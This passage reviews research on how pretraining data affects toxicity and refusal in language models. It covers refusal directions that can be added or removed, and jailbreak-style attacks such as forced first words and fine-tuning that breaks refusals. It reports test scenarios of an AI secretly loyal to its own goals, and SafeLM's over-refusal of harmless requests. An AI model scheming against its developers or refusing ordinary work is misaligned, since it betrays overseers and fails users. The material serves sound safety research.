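O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for this kind of knowledge than for toxicity because facts about a virus are precise and appear in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Rudeness requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from text that passes any reasonable filter. Longpre's results fit this explanation, since even the cut-off of 0.3 only lowered the toxicity score on already toxic prompts from 84.6 to 55.0. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025),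 a project that filtered harmful web text and rewrote some of it with explanations of the harm. These models didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues present their distinction between knowledge and behaviour as speculation, but it explains these results better than a general rule that harmful text is good or bad for a model.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens, which reduced the models' knowledge of related subjects such as biology less than removing whole documents did. The filtered models answered far fewer medical questions correctly, yet they learned to refuse such questions better than unfiltered models did. So a model doesn't need to know a subject well to learn to refuse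 questions about it. Perhaps it only has to recognize that a question is about medicine, which takes little medical knowledge. Telling a threat from a news report about the same threat is harder, so exposure to harmful text should matter more for that task.

### What automatic filters remove by mistake

A toxicity filter repeats the mistakes of the classifier it uses. Perspective, for example, sometimes wrongly flags African American English and mentions of minorities as toxic, so a filter that uses it removes some harmless text of both kinds from the training data. The same mistakes distort measurements of toxicity when Perspective scores a model's output.

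Longpre and colleagues describe two audits of C4 that led to opposite recommendations. Dodge and colleagues found that the filtered corpus contained little English from American minority communities or from countries such as India and Nigeria, and advised against this kind of filtering. Luccioni and Viviano found that it still contained a significant amount of hate speech and sexual content, and called for stronger filters. Both findings can be true, because a crude filter can delete a lot of harmless text and still miss much of the harmful text.

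*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) summarises two studies, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Welbl and colleagues, that both found that detoxifying the training data marginalised minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. A model trained on less text in a dialect predicts that dialect less well, so it works less well for the people who speak it.

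Mistaken deletions may also do particular damage to a model's ability to tell harmful text from harmless text. The documents most likely to be wrongly flagged include a victim's account of abuse, a group's friendly use of a word that was once a slur against it, and a historian's discussion of an election poster. These texts show a model that the same word can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. A filter that scores whole documents may also delete a moderator's warning along with the comment that provoked it. None of these studies measured this effect separately, so its size is unknown.

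Selecting for well-written text doesn't avoid these problems. Longpre and colleagues found that a quality filter favouring text similar to Wikipedia and books made their models write more toxic text. They also cite Gururangan and colleagues, who found that GPT-3's quality filter favoured writing associated with wealthier postcodes.

### Choosing a filter for a large model

The best filter depends on how the model will be used. If people will use the base model as it is, removing the most toxic documents greatly reduces toxic output and only slightly weakens the model's ability to recognize toxic text. If developers will steer or tune the model, the 4chan experiments suggest keeping some toxic text. According to *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), Meta left unsafe text in Llama 2's corpus partly to make the model more useful for detecting hate speech. The case for filtering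 is stronger for dangerous technical knowledge, because missing facts are hard to restore and few users need them.

Developers of current models still filter their pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal data and sexually explicit or similar content before pretraining, followed by separate safety training. The model's developers plan more specific filters for individual harms. O'Brien and colleagues complain that none of the leading developers who mention such filtering explain precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Public evidence on toxicity filtering therefore comes mainly from models with one or two billion parameters.

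Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering removed knowledge more effectively as the models grew. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the largest document-filtered model. This trend may continue in larger models, but it isn't direct evidence about toxicity, which a model can learn from far less specialised text.

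The 10% optimum for 4chan text is much less likely to carry over to large models. That mixture contained about 2 billion tokens from 4chan, and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain ten times as many toxic tokens even if only 0.2% of it were toxic. If a model needs a certain number of examples to represent toxicity well, lightly filtered web text probably already contains enough for a large model. But a large model might still benefit from more toxic text if its share of the data is what matters. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because the number of toxic tokens and their share rose together. Training models of several sizes on the same number of toxic tokens but different amounts of clean text would help separate the two.

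## Refusal in base models

Researchers commonly assumed that refusal comes only from tuning. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues state that "base models do not refuse harmful requests", but they also report there that a pattern closely tied to refusal in tuned models already appears in the corresponding base models.

### The refusal direction

The pattern is a direction in the model's hidden states. To find it, Arditi and colleagues gave each tuned model 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and averaged the hidden states for each set. At layer $l$ and token position $i$, the difference between the two averages is

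$$r_i^{l} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_i^{l}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_i^{l}(x),$$

where $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones and $h_i^{l}(x)$ is the hidden state for instruction $x$. If a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 4) for harmless ones, the direction would be (4, −3).

Each layer, and each formatting token after the instruction, gives a different candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on 64 more instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else. Adding this direction to a tuned model's hidden states made the model refuse harmless requests too. The tuned version of Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be harmful. They report that a single direction controls refusal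 in each of 13 tuned models, which range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

To measure how strongly a hidden state $h$ expresses the direction, they used cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}.$$

This is 1 when $h$ and $r$ point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With $r$ = (4, −3), the state (5, 0) has similarity 20/25 = 0.8, and the state (3, 4) has similarity 0. Doubling every number in a state doesn't change its similarity.

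For four pairs of base and tuned models, Arditi and colleagues measured how similar the tuned model's refusal direction was to the base model's hidden states. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the tuned models. They conclude that tuning uses a direction that already exists in the base model rather than creating a new one.

That doesn't mean the base models were about to refuse. They received only the instruction and a line break, with nothing to indicate that an assistant would answer. The researchers say a base model doesn't refuse in that situation, so the direction was strongly expressed where refusal was unlikely. More plausibly, the base models represented something about the instruction, perhaps that it was harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that even tuned models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and Arditi and colleagues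 acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different collections, so the direction, as with probes, may partly reflect differences in style.

### One hundred harmful requests

Later in 2024, four researchers tested directly whether base models refuse harmful requests by giving them 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench and reading the answers. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. Qwen and Gemma have tuned versions from the same developers. For LLaMA 1, the tuned version was Vicuna 7B.

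The researchers put each request into a chat format. The Qwen base model worked with its developer's format. With Google's format, Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the researchers changed the responder's label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they used only the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT". They left out the description of a helpful assistant that normally opens Vicuna's prompts because it might have given the base model too much help.

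The models always chose the most likely next token. The researchers identified refusals by their opening phrases. These are the averages across the three pairs:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 48% | 3% |
| Tuned models | 90% | 3% |

The common assumption was therefore wrong about these three base models. They refused few harmless requests, so they weren't declining everything. Many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma read much like those of a tuned model.

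Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful. At these rates, the base model would refuse 24 of the harmful requests and let 26 through, while the tuned model would refuse 45 and let 5 through. Each model would also refuse about 28 of the 950 harmless requests. The base model refuses harmful requests at 16 times the rate of harmless ones, but more than half of its refusals would still be of harmless requests because those are so much more common. Not every request the base model lets through would get a usable answer.

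The researchers then computed a separate refusal direction for each base and tuned model from 32 pairs of instructions. Adding the direction to the base models' hidden states raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, whether the direction came from the base or the tuned version. Removing it lowered refusals in Qwen and Gemma but made little difference in LLaMA 1. They conclude that tuning strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma and may have changed LLaMA 1 more drastically.

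The 88% is weaker evidence of filtering than the original 48%. Adding the direction also made the base models refuse harmless requests, so it makes a model more likely to refuse in general without making it more selective. The direction also came from labelled instructions that people had to supply, whereas the gap between 48% and 3% appeared without them.

### Base models from before ChatGPT

ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, spread across the web soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. The developers of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 trained these models later, and may also have filtered or supplemented the pretraining text in ways that encourage refusals. These two models therefore can't show whether older web text would have been enough to produce refusals.

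LLaMA 1 is a better test because Meta collected the web pages in its training data before ChatGPT's release. Sources such as code and books made up less than a tenth of the training text and are unlikely to contain a chatbot's refusals. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so it didn't need ChatGPT transcripts to learn to refuse.

LLaMA 1's refusals tended to be a short, blunt sentence, while Vicuna's were long explanations of why the request was wrong. When the researchers added LLaMA 1's own refusal direction, the model often refused harmless requests with a claim that it didn't understand them or couldn't carry them out. They call this "incompetent refusal", and one of them later described it as frequent in LLaMA 1. The model was also rather poor at answering in general and sometimes only repeated the instruction.

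One of the researchers later tried Pythia-12B, an open model pretrained on the Pile, a text collection from 2020, well before ChatGPT. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With Vicuna's opening description restored, it refused 100%, and in many of those refusals it claimed to be unable to do the task. The description mentions an artificial intelligence assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, but doesn't mention harm.

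The 100% would be remarkable if Pythia still answered harmless requests, but the researcher gave no figure for those. A weak model that has just read about a polite assistant might write "I'm sorry" in reply to almost anything. The 13% probably better reflects what Pythia does by default, and it is far below the figure for LLaMA 1. Qi and colleagues had earlier tested the base model of Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining text ends in September 2022, and according to the four researchers it also refused harmful requests.

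Base models may have learned to refuse from text that predates chatbots. One of the four researchers guesses that sentences such as "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how" are very common online, because people write them on help forums when they can't answer a question. The label "Assistant" may also matter. In ordinary text, an assistant given an outrageous order has a fair chance of objecting, whereas a villain's henchman usually obeys. If so, a base model should refuse less often when its prompt uses the label "Henchman" instead.

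### When the model says it doesn't know how

Under the definition used so far, "I don't know how" counts as a refusal, because the definition accepts any stated reason. Whether it is also filtering depends on what prompted it. For example, questions about getting through a neighbour's locked door and adjusting the escapement of an antique clock both require specialised knowledge to answer. A model that claims ignorance in both cases is responding to difficulty, but if it does so only for the door, harm is a more likely explanation.

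The comparison between 48% and 3% doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks such as naming five foods native to Mexico. A model that declined every difficult task and attempted every easy one could produce a similar gap even if it couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The obvious control is a set of harmless questions as obscure as the harmful ones, and running it would take little effort.

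When a base model responds to a harmful request by claiming ignorance, it would also help to test whether it can answer a harmless question on the same subject, such as one from a locksmith's exam. If it answers that correctly but responds to a would-be burglar that it knows nothing about locks, the claim would be false, but the refusal would depend on the purpose of the request, which is what a filter needs. A refusal that reflects a real lack of knowledge is much weaker evidence that the model has learned to filter, and it would be a poor safeguard because a better model could answer the question.

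Size alone doesn't explain which models refuse by saying they can't help. Many of Qwen 1.5's refusals sounded like a tuned model's, although it was by far the smallest of the three, with half a billion parameters to LLaMA 1's 7 billion. The difference in training text seems a likelier cause, but three models are too few to confirm it.

These pleas also make it harder to count refusals by their wording. Arditi and colleagues searched for 12 phrases, including "I cannot" and "I'm unable to". Their method counts "I cannot understand the question" as a refusal but misses "I don't know how to do that". The researchers who tested the three base models used a similar list and read the answers as a check. They expected that the list had missed some refusals, particularly from base models, which don't stick to the usual phrases.

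### Later tests

With 100 requests, a measured rate of 48% for one model could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. Averaging three models reduces that error, but three very different models are a small sample for generalising about base models. The researchers advise against relying on the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's answers a lot. Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% is an extreme case.

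Newer experiments have found that many base models refuse harmful requests, but the measured refusal rates differ. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base models and their tuned versions on 200 harmful requests from another collection, GuidedBench, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards.

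| Model | Requests | Base version refused | Tuned version refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 21% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GuidedBench | 47.5% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-8B | GuidedBench | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GuidedBench | 97.5% | 100% |

Llama-3.1-8B was tested twice, and its base version refused 21% of harmful requests in one test and 47.5% in the other. The tests used different requests, and may also have used different prompt formats and ways of counting refusals. The tuned version's rate was nearly the same in both. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and both figures are reasonable for Llama. Du and colleagues also gave the models 100 harmless instructions. The base model refused only 1% of them, so its refusals were selective, even though it did not refuse most of the harmful requests.

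The three models tested on GuidedBench are easier to compare because they received the same requests. Before tuning, Qwen3.5-9B refused more than three times as often as Ministral-3-8B, although the two are about the same size. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* suggests that developers may now build safety into pretraining, by filtering the data or including examples of safe behaviour. For a base model that refuses 97.5% of harmful requests, that seems more plausible than learning to refuse from ordinary web pages. The comparison used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the Qwen base model refuses harmless ones.

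*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports that Falcon3-7B-Base, a recent base model, does not refuse. The paper gives an unsafe rate of 73% for it, but warns that much of this output was degenerate text and not an attempt to comply. An automatic judge can therefore mark answers as unsafe that a person would find merely confused. Still, Falcon shows that pretraining a model of about 7 billion parameters on recent text doesn't guarantee that it will refuse.

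### Whether tuning keeps the direction

Du and colleagues also compared refusal directions from three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's tuned version, and a version that other developers had tuned only on example answers. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with both of the others, which at first seems to contradict the claim that tuning makes use of an existing direction.

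The two findings can both be true because the studies tested different things. Arditi and colleagues took the tuned model's direction and tested whether harmful and harmless instructions differed along it in the base model. Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's own difference between harmful and harmless instructions pointed the same way. Suppose the tuned direction is (1, 0), and the base model's average states for the two kinds of instruction differ by (2, 6). The averages are then 2 units apart along the tuned direction, but the cosine similarity between the directions is only $2/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.32. The 6 could come from anything else that distinguishes the two sets of instructions, such as topic or phrasing.

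Du and colleagues then added the base model's direction to each version while it responded to harmless requests. Refusals rose from 1% to 59% in the base model and reached 85% in the version tuned on example answers, but only 8% in Meta's tuned version. Meta's version refused every harmless request when the researchers added its own direction instead. How strongly the base model's direction still causes refusals after tuning therefore seems to depend on the kind of tuning.

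They report the same limited transfer for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models in which the earlier researchers thought tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. Those researchers had mostly worked the other way, successfully transferring directions from the tuned model to the base model. One possible explanation is that a tuned model's direction contains less that is unrelated to refusal. The base model can already respond to the refusal-related part, while a tuned model may no longer respond to the mixture in a base model's direction.

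Tuning doesn't change every direction this much. Du and colleagues repeated the comparison for truthfulness, using the difference between average hidden states for true and false statements. The truthfulness directions in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were very similar. When a probe trained on the base model was used to classify statements in Meta's tuned version, its accuracy was within four percentage points of the tuned version's own probe on all six sets of statements. The low similarity for refusal is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of further training.

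## Feedback that reaches a model through its pretraining text

The base version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5% of harmful requests. Whether it learned this without explicit correction depends on its pretraining text. If that text included many conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests, the model was trained on demonstrations of refusal, as a tuned model is, but earlier and mixed in with other text.

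### Degrees of feedback

Suppose the people who prepared a corpus changed their minds about what is harmful. With an unfiltered copy of the web, the training would stay the same. With a filtered copy, the model would see a different selection of documents, but each document would read as before. If the developers had added labels or refusals, the words that the model has to predict would change as well, which makes this the clearest case of explicit correction. Real corpora range between these cases:

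| Pretraining text | How feedback gets in | Explicit correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from before ChatGPT | Only through people's comments on each other's words | No |
| Web pages since November 2022 | People post answers from tuned chatbots | At second hand |
| Text that passed a safety classifier | The classifier decides which documents remain | Not in the text itself |
| Text mixed with instruction data or model-written pages | The additions show what a good answer looks like | Usually |
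| Text that developers labelled or wrote to teach safety | Labels, refusals and lessons | Yes |

Even old web pages contain judgements, such as a moderator's warning under an abusive comment. But the moderator wrote it to address the commenter, not to train a model.

Many current base models belong in the third or fourth row. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text for unsafe content, and Alibaba added instruction data and model-written text to Qwen2's corpus. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the generation before Qwen2, were two of the three base models that together refused 48% of harmful requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 report and Alibaba's Qwen3 report as further examples of filtering before pretraining.

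A filter only removes text, but it can still teach a model to refuse by making refusals more common in the text that remains. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 exchanges in which somebody asks for help with a crime, and the other person helps in 700 and refuses in 300. A filter removes 90% of the helpful replies, and also 20% of the refusals because they mention the same crimes. That leaves 70 helpful replies and 240 refusals, so the share of refusals rises from 30% to 77%. A model that imitates the filtered text well will refuse much more often than one that imitates the original, even though no label marked refusal as the right reply. Its refusals would therefore be poor evidence of what a model learns from unfiltered web text.

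### Chatbot answers on the web

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with human feedback. When somebody posts one of ChatGPT's refusals on a forum and another company's model learns to predict it, that model learns indirectly from OpenAI's feedback.

Even a tiny share of chatbot text in the corpus could matter. If one token in 100,000 came from a chatbot's answer, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain 100 million of them. If only 3% of those were in refusals, the corpus would contain 3 million tokens of refusals. InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations would total 2.6 million tokens, at 200 tokens each. This comparison somewhat overstates the web text's influence, because tuning comes last and concentrates on its examples.

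Posted answers are probably also unrepresentative of what chatbots usually write, because people like to share absurd refusals and tricks that got a chatbot to misbehave. A base model could therefore learn exaggerated caution from some pages and learn from others that an assistant gives in when the user offers a suitable cover story.

LLaMA 1 and Pythia refused some harmful requests after training on older text, but those results don't show how much of a 2026 base model's refusal comes from transcripts.

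### Marking sentences as good or bad

Korbak and colleagues put feedback into pretraining on purpose. Besides filtering, they tried *conditional training*, in which a classifier scores each sentence and the researchers put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. If $x_i$ is a sentence and $c_i$ is its marker, the model learns, in essence, to maximise

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid c_1, x_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}, x_{i-1}, c_i).$$

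Suppose half of the replies in one kind of forum thread are insults. An ordinary model would predict an insult half of the time. A conditional model could learn to predict an insult 2% of the time after the "good" marker and 98% of the time after the "bad" one. Whoever uses the model then puts the "good" marker in the prompt. Unlike filtering, this lets the model learn from the insults without writing them by default.

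According to the summary in *Safety Pretraining*, the method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models with about 100 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The method clearly counts as explicit correction because it labels every sentence with a verdict. It is now mainly of historical importance, since several later projects also keep harmful text and label it.

### Rewritten pages, refusals and tags

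*Safety Pretraining* describes a much larger attempt, a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. The researchers started from 10,000 texts that GPT-4 had rated for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They trained a small classifier on these ratings and used both it and a tuned Qwen 2.5-7B model to score the corpus. Each text received the higher of its two scores, which reduced the risk of missing harmful material.

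Llama-3.1-8B rewrote texts with scores from 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why people committed them. The rewritten texts totaled about 100 billion tokens.

The researchers converted texts with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. To make the dialogues more varied and realistic, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations. They then had Llama turn the dialogues into educational articles about the same moral points.

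Most of the feedback therefore came from tuned models, which had their own biases. When the researchers tried Llama-3.1-8B as a scorer, it gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. They used other models for the final scores but kept using Llama for the writing.

Finally, the researchers inserted a special tag at a random 5% of positions in harmful texts and never in safe ones. To predict these tags well, a model has to estimate how likely it is that the text so far is harmful. If its estimate is 100%, the best probability for a tag at the next position is about 5%. If its estimate is 40%, the best probability is 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. The tag's probability therefore provides a running estimate of harm that anyone can read without asking the model a question.

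Safe Beam Search uses this estimate as the model generates text. At each step, it extends several drafts by one token in several ways and discards the half with the highest probability of a tag coming next. From the rest, it keeps the drafts to which the model assigns the highest probability. If four drafts had tag probabilities of 4%, 2%, 0.5% and 0.1%, the algorithm would discard the first two even if they were the most likely drafts. Because it always discards half, it needlessly loses some drafts when all are harmless and can only choose among the less harmful ones when all are harmful.

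To test the base model before any tuning, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as the beginnings of texts and had the model continue them. The attack success rate was 44% for a base model with standard pretraining and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. This is good evidence that a base model can learn to avoid harmful continuations. But the training text contained thousands of worked examples of how to respond to harm, so the model received explicit correction, as it would in tuning, even though the training objective was still next-token prediction.

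### Which models the 38.8% and 8.4% describe

The abstract of *Safety Pretraining* gives different figures, a fall in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%. These don't describe base models. The researchers first tuned their models on instructions, including safety examples, and then trained them on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Such harmless training often weakens a model's refusals. After both steps, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model pretrained on raw data. The 8.4% almost certainly comes from the same stage, where the researchers report about 8% for the model with harmfulness tags.

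They also measured the effect of each addition at this stage:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after safety tuning and mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten texts added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With educational articles added | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags added | about 8% |

When the researchers removed all the suspect text, attack success rose by five points. It fell only when they replaced the text with something else. Attack success was about 30% when they added tags only during tuning, so the model benefited from seeing the tags throughout pretraining. Even the "raw" data was already partly filtered, because much of it came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had picked for educational value.

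Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested the released SafeLM in *Can Native Safety Travel?* and confirmed that it stays safe after mathematics training. After safety tuning, SafeLM's average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests was 0.16%, and the mathematics training raised it only to 0.80%. For SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size with the same safety tuning, the rate rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. O'Brien and colleagues had found no consistent advantage when they retrained models from the same project as SafeLM, so the benefit may depend on what the new training data contains.

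SafeLM also did much worse on ordinary tests, averaging 27.42% against 48.00% for SmolLM2. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, it scored 26.56%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pretraining may have lowered its scores. The controlled comparison in *Safety Pretraining* doesn't support that explanation, because the model trained on raw data did no better on MMLU (27.4%) than the one trained with the rewritten texts, refusals and articles (28.8%). SmolLM2 is a stronger model with different pretraining.

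A model that scores near chance on general knowledge may write fewer harmful answers because it lacks the knowledge to write them, so the retest's safety results don't isolate the effect of safety pretraining. The original comparison isolates that effect better because its models, which ended at 38.8% and 20.0%, had similar abilities.

### Safety comments between sentences

Li and colleagues inserted short comments into otherwise unchanged web text, a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divided each document into segments of at most 100 words, normally without splitting a sentence. A small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, supplied the comment after each segment, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. They also added an end-of-document token after each unsafe segment so that the model would learn to stop there.

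Here each comment is always a judgment of the words just before it, whereas in SafeLM's training text a tag could appear before the harmful passage it was meant to mark. The model writes these comments as part of its own output and usually stops after writing "Unsafe". This requires no special search algorithm.

The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and, before any tuning, ran the same kind of completion test as for SafeLM. The attack success rate was 9.89% for the standard base model and 2.92% for the one with safety comments. In a variant, another model also wrote a hint of about 15 words about the next segment's topic, and the rate fell to 1.01%.

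The standard model's 9.89% is lower than the 11% of SafeLM's base version in the earlier paper, where a standard model scored 44%. Comparing figures across the two papers can't establish which method works better, because the standard models had different amounts of training and the two teams may have judged the answers differently. Only the reductions within each paper are informative.

The comments also improved recognition of unsafe responses. After tuning, the model that had seen comments in both pretraining and tuning identified 91.2% of unsafe responses, against 80.4% for a model that had seen comments only during tuning. The classifier that wrote the comments identified 91.3% on the same collection of tests. Nearly matching the classifier is impressive for a by-product of next-token prediction, but it is also what one would expect from explicit correction, since the model trained on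 billions of words with the classifier's verdicts attached.

The base model's better behaviour disappeared after ordinary tuning. Li and colleagues forced the tuned models to begin their answers with the first few characters of a harmful reply. Without comments in either stage, 64.2% of the answers were harmful, compared with 65.5% with comments only in pretraining, 17.7% with comments only in tuning, and 7.5% with comments in both. Comments in pretraining helped a good deal, but only when the tuning data also contained them.

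Further training could also remove the habit. The habit survived best when the company serving the model could add some of its own tuning data and start every answer with the opening of a comment. Without these two measures, attack success rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless training and from 7% to 79.5% after training on harmful examples. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can omit both measures.

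### Harmful answers from harmless text

Li and colleagues argue that cleaning the data cannot be enough, because a model can infer harmful answers from harmless statements. To test this, they invented a small world of drugs and their effects. The statement "drug B leads to heart failure" is a useful warning, but a model that can reverse it can also tell someone who wants to hurt a person which drug causes heart failure.

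In this world, only the reversed statements about dangerous effects count as harmful. The researchers pretrained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of the text, then taught all of them to refuse harmful requests. Every model refused when asked directly. The researchers then tried to break the refusals in two ways, by forcing the first word of the answer and by training the models further on harmless questions.

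| Pretraining text | Harmful answers after a forced first word | Harmful answers after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety comments added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Models trained without the harmful statements could still name the dangerous drug in many cases. Also removing the warnings about side effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. With safety comments, accuracy on those questions was 75.00%.

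The advantage over rewriting is less surprising than it looks, because a sentence that names the drug and warns that using it this way is dangerous still contains the name, so a model can learn the fact from it. The experiment also tests only one simple kind of rewriting. SafeLM's training included refusal dialogues and articles about why a request is wrong, and this experiment used nothing similar during pretraining.

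The experiment is more convincing about removal. O'Brien and colleagues could remove nearly all the relevant biology from their corpus because they could identify it by its specialist vocabulary. A warning on a medicine label is much harder to remove without making the model less useful. Knowing the warning may be enough to answer the harmful question, so a developer who wants the model to keep that knowledge has to teach the model when not to use it.

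### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

Li and colleagues also criticise SafeLM for refusing harmless requests. On 300 everyday requests, a judge rated 88.7% of its answers helpful, compared with 93.7% for their standard model and 96.0% for the model with safety comments. SafeLM declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. It also declined to write an advertisement for a new nappy.

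SafeLM followed precise formatting instructions in only 13.1% of cases, against 27.4% for the standard model, which the researchers attribute to severe over-refusal. Over-refusal may be part of the reason, but the two models also had different instruction tuning. SafeLM's answers beat a fixed set of reference answers 38% of the time, against 23.3% for the standard model's, so it was not worse on every measure.

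In the SafeLM team's own test, however, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the standard one on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. Both results can be right, since a model may learn to handle sensitive-sounding questions and still refuse odd but innocent ones. All of these tests used tuned models, so they don't show whether SafeLM learned its excessive caution from the refusals in its pretraining text or from the safety examples in its tuning.

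### Rewarding a model during pretraining

As janus pointed out, a model never writes anything of its own in ordinary pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) instead cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens and had the model write its own versions of the next chunk. A tuned model judged these for safety and quality, and training made the best version more likely relative to the worst. In some experiments, another tuned model also rewrote the original chunk if it was unsafe. They left the text before the chunk unchanged, so the model practised following a harmful opening with safe text.

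The new method raised the average safety score of an already pretrained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters from 76.9 to 91.1. Ordinary training on the same documents, which the researchers had selected for unsafe content, lowered it slightly to 75.5. For models trained from scratch, the score was 85.2 with ordinary pretraining and 97.5 with the best version of the new method. Next-token prediction on the rewritten chunks, without any judging, reached 96.7.

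The model trained from scratch in the ordinary way thus looked safer than the original Llama, at 85.2 against 76.9, but it wrote very badly. A judge preferred its text to Llama's only 1.3% of the time. In another trial, a model trained on its own unjudged output ended up producing meaningless strings, which counted as safe. Because bad text can score as safe, the 97.5 should be treated with caution, although the model that earned it wrote much better than the ordinary one and won 32.4% of its comparisons with Llama on ordinary openings.

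This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, applied at an earlier stage. A model can now receive thousands of judgements on its own writing before the stage labelled tuning, so "pretraining" no longer reliably means learning without correction.

### What a model reads about AI

A base model that continues a conversation with an assistant has to predict what such an assistant would do, and much of what the web says about AI is alarming. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how the model itself behaves as the assistant. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the models would know the test format.

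One model received the text unfiltered. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out discussion of AI and stories about sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced with other documents from the same corpus. Two further models received the unfiltered text plus about 1% model-written documents, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved either well or badly. These documents included news articles, research papers and stories.

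In the test, the researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a situation with a choice of two actions. For example, an AI asked to design its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The model-written documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, which came from articles. The researchers generated none for the second set, which came from textbooks.

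| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 6% on the textbook questions is the most impressive result because the model had not read documents about those situations. It had apparently learned something general about how an AI assistant behaves. The documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, and it did not carry over to the textbook questions.

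Random choice between two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% shows little preference either way, rather than a tendency to scheme learned from science fiction. The filtered model clearly preferred the good option, even though it had read very little about how AI should behave. One possible explanation is that both models learned from ordinary text about people which action is more decent, but text about AI weakened this lesson in the unfiltered model for characters called AI assistants.

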